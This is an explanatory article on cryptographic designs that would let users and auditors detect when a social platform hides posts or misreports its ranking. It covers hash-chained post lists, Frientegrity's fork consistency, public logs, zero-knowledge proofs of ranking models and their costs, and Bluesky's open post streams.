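An auditor who finds a gap in exposure can't compare it with the platform's own records unless the platform shares them. Engineers have designed social networks in which users' software keeps enough of the record to detect when a provider shows different people different versions of it. The designs rely on fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from pieces of data. In practice, nobody can find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

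### A signed list of posts

Suppose an author numbers every post, and the author's app calculates a fingerprint for each:

fingerprint(n) = H(n, text of post n, fingerprint(n − 1))

H is the function that produces the fingerprint. The app signs the result with a secret key that only the author has, and followers' apps check the signature with a matching public key. With fingerprints shortened to four characters, the list might look like this:

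| Number | Post | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council meets tonight | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | The mayor took money from a builder | 7c2e | b914 |
| 3 | The meeting has moved to Friday | b914 | 05da |

Suppose the platform wants to hide post 2 from a follower named Ben. If it sends him posts 1 and 3, his app will detect the gap, because post 3 carries the fingerprint b914 and Ben has no post that matches it. If the platform rewrites post 2, the signature will be wrong. The platform can avoid immediate detection only by withholding post 2 and everything after it. Ben's list then ends at 7c2e and looks complete.

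Another follower, Ana, has all three posts. She texts Ben her latest number and fingerprint, 3 and 05da, and he sees that his list is out of date. A short delay could explain this, but if the platform still refuses to send the missing posts, Ben has good evidence that it is withholding them.

This comparison gives stronger evidence than asking followers what they received, because it doesn't depend on their memory or how often they open the app. But it must include at least one affected follower to detect suppression. If the platform withholds posts from 10% of followers, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). If it withholds them from 1%, the author needs 299 followers for the same chance. The author could more easily publish the latest fingerprint on their own website, where every follower's app could check it.

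A complete list doesn't show that the platform ranked the posts fairly, because Ben's phone could hold all three posts while his feed shows him only the first and third. But it does let him reliably calculate what share of an author's posts his feed showed him. If his app holds 50 of the author's posts and his feed showed him six, his exposure rate for that author is 12%.

### Fork consistency and Frientegrity

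A comment thread has many authors, so the provider has to order their entries. It could show two readers different versions, which computer scientists call equivocation. *Social Networking with Frientegrity* (Feldman, Blankstein and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Bloggers claimed that the site hid a user's posts from followers while still showing them to the user.

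Fork consistency makes equivocation hard to sustain. If the provider shows two readers different histories, it must hide each reader's later updates from the other, because a single one would expose the difference. Frientegrity uses a slightly weaker version, fork* consistency, under which two readers may have to exchange two messages instead of one before they detect the problem.

Each time a user posts, their app attaches the latest thread fingerprint it received from the provider, along with the provider's signature. Other readers' apps recalculate the fingerprint for the same point in their own copies. If the fingerprints differ, the provider has shown users different versions of the thread, and its signatures are evidence of this.

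Checking a long chain of fingerprints from the beginning is slow, so Frientegrity stores them in a hash tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. An app can check recent entries against the root without downloading the rest. It relies on other users to have checked the older entries, and looks back until the number of different users who have vouched for them is one more than the number of dishonest users the system is set to tolerate.

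Feldman and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed and data overhead. Reading an author's five latest updates took about 6 milliseconds, and writing one took about 10. With a simple chain, reading from a history of 25,000 entries would have taken about 10 seconds. The checks added 11,300 bytes to each read, and fetching posts from 500 friends would take about 1.8 seconds. The test machines shared one local network and kept all data in memory, so a real service would be slower. Even so, the checks are clearly practical.

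The design can also link a repost to the original. A provider that wanted to suppress the original would then have to suppress all later posts by its author and by everyone who reposted it.

Frientegrity can't stop a provider from blocking a user completely or deleting their data. It also doesn't offer a way to check a provider's ranking, because the provider can't read the encrypted posts it stores and the reader's own app filters and orders them. Public posts don't need encryption, so a platform like X could adopt the history checks and keep its ranking model, but the checks would not cover the model's decisions.

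### Comparing public logs

The web already uses a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to catch false website certificates. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine, so a company that issues one to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence that they were logged.

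Each log is a hash tree, and its operator regularly signs the root. The operator can prove that the log contains a given certificate, or that today's log extends yesterday's without changing earlier entries. In a log of a million entries, proving that it contains a certificate takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million), or 640 bytes.

An operator could still show one log to a victim and another to everyone else. To catch this, users have to exchange the signed roots they received. If the operator signed two different roots for a log of the same size, it has shown people different logs. Exchanging roots directly between browsers could reveal which sites people visit, so organizations that monitor the logs are better placed to compare the roots.

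A social platform could log its visibility labels in the same way. It would publish a fingerprint of each label when applying it, and could not later alter or backdate the record without detection. But it could still apply a label without logging it. Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, whereas X controls both the labels and the app that would have to reject unlogged ones.

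### Proving that a ranking model ran

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program produced a certain output without revealing the program's private data. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter’s Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, proposed using such proofs after Twitter published its ranking code but withheld the model's weights:

1. Twitter publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to one version of the model.
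2. For a given viewer and post, Twitter calculates the score and a proof that the committed model produced it.
3. The viewer's device checks the proof without receiving the weights.

A viewer who suspects that Twitter has pushed a post down can request proofs of the ranking model's scores for that post and for posts that did appear. If the missing post has a higher score than the others, something other than the ranking model kept it out. That could be a secret restriction or an ordinary filter, because the proofs don't check the steps outside the ranking model.

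Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, measured how long proofs take for Twitter's model, which had 48.1 million parameters. One proof took 358.7 seconds on a server with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, and checking it took 22 milliseconds. At roughly $2 an hour for such a server, a proof costs about 20 cents. Twitter ranked about 1,500 candidates for each feed in 2023, so proving all their scores would take about 149 hours and cost $300. A more practical spot check of one suspect post and 20 others would take about two hours and cost $4.

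Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a "censorship audit" and tested it on a small film recommender. The audit estimates where the committed model ranks an item by comparing it with a random sample of others. For a margin of error ε and 90% confidence, the required sample is:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (2ε²)

An audit with a margin of five percentage points requires 600 items, and the proofs cost $0.42 in total. Narrowing the margin to one point requires 14,979 items and raises the total to $10.59. On Twitter's model, at 20 cents per proof, the smaller audit would cost about $120.

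Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could also train the film recommender twice, with one change between the runs, and prove both results for a total of $8,456. Comparing the two runs comes closer to measuring suppression, because it can show what the model would have recommended without a particular restriction in its training data. A large platform's model would cost far more to train this way.

A proof of computation doesn't show that the model or its labels are fair. If a platform gives the model a false record of what a viewer likes, the proof will still be valid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit also needs a trustworthy source of data. A model that learned to rank an author low while a label was hiding their posts from journalists would also produce a valid proof.

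*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes also attaching the fingerprint of the weights to published test results, so that users can check that the model serving them is the one that was tested. Published code can't provide this assurance, because outsiders don't know whether the platform is running it. But a platform could give auditors one fingerprint and journalists another, so it should publish the fingerprint in a public log where everyone can check that theirs matches.

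### Cheaper proofs since 2024

Recent progress has mostly involved language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). In November 2026, Solberg proved the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents (*Sable*, 2026). That model has more than 600 times as many parameters as Twitter's did, and its proof took about a quarter as long as the proof for Twitter's model, though on very different hardware.

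Sable's proofs don't fully hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. FlashProve, which Anthropic announced the same month in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, each proof checks only one token by default.

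X's ranking model is also a transformer, so much of this work should carry over. X would have to serve a version that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary slightly with how the hardware groups the calculations. Switching to whole numbers could change the rankings. Solberg's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

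A platform could prove only a sample of its feeds. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to run it, so proving one feed in 1,000 would add 4% to 5% to the model's computing time. The platform would have to publish fingerprints of all the scores before learning which feeds the auditor had chosen. Otherwise, it could run the model it claims to use on those feeds and a different one on the rest. Random checks could easily miss a restriction on one author, so authors and viewers would need to choose some of the feeds themselves.

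Some faster methods offer weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and reveals only a few. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with the older system. One check can miss tampering, but repeated checks make tampering risky. Specialized chips that certify which program ran are also fast, but Xia and colleagues note that users have to trust the chip manufacturer.

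### Public post streams

The open protocol behind Bluesky, a social network similar to X, makes some of these checks possible. A hosting server stores each account's posts, likes, reposts and follows in a signed hash tree. Servers called relays combine updates from many accounts into a stream that anyone can read.

On Bluesky, an outsider can therefore build a chronological baseline for any account, including followers of very small authors, by listing the posts it could have received from the accounts it follows. Researchers need volunteers and restricted data to do this on X. On Bluesky, they still can't see private settings, such as muted words, or which posts the app displayed. They therefore still need volunteers to record their feeds, but they no longer have to reconstruct what was missing.

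A relay could drop an author's posts from the stream. An outsider can check for this by fetching the account's records from its hosting server and comparing them with the stream. The signatures give weaker protection than in the example of Ana and Ben, because the hosting server usually holds the account's signing key. They also cover only the account's current records, not a permanent, numbered history in which a deleted post would leave a gap.

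The stream also lets outside developers write their own ranking programs and offer rival feeds that users can add to their Bluesky app. An author who suspects the default feed of suppressing their posts can ask followers to compare it with a rival, and readers who dislike the default can switch. A difference between the feeds doesn't prove suppression, because two fair programs can rank the same posts differently. Rival feeds can also suppress posts, and the app can still hide a post that a rival feed recommends.

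### What is in use and what adoption would require

| Design | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed post list | The reader has every post up to a given number | Whether the feed showed them | Bluesky signs current records only |
| Fork-consistent history | Readers who exchange updates have the same history | Ranking and complete blocks | Frientegrity was a research prototype |
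| Public log | Everyone who compares roots has the same log | Anything the operator left out | Website certificates |
| Proof of ranking | The committed model produced the score from the given inputs | Whether the inputs, model and labels are fair | Small-scale |
| Public post stream | Which posts a follower could have received | Which posts the app showed | Bluesky |

Giza, a company that built a recommender for the site Rekt News, provides a small-scale example of a proof of ranking. Giza says the site can prove that each recommendation came from its published algorithm, and that readers' browsers can check the proof. Proving this is much easier for a site with a public algorithm than for a platform with a secret model and billions of posts.

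Signed histories would require apps that check them. If the platform writes the only app, it can leave the checks out, so users need independent apps or a way to verify the official one. They also need a way to recover a lost key without letting the platform impersonate them. The platform can allow deletion by erasing a post's text and keeping its fingerprint. The app should add a random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, or someone could identify a short deleted post by guessing its words.

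None of these designs records what the platform put in each person's feed. A platform could do so by signing a receipt for each batch of posts it sends, listing the posts in order with the time. If ten journalists shared their receipts, an author could compare them with the signed post list to see which posts the platform had sent to each journalist. The platform could not plausibly dispute its own signatures, although a receipt wouldn't prove that a journalist scrolled far enough to see a post.

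Feldman and colleagues expected fear of lawsuits and lost reputation to deter providers once users could detect misbehavior. That fear also gives platforms a reason not to adopt the checks, so regulators may have to require them. Publishing a fingerprint of the ranking model with each code release would be an easy first step, because it requires no new proofs and doesn't reveal the weights.
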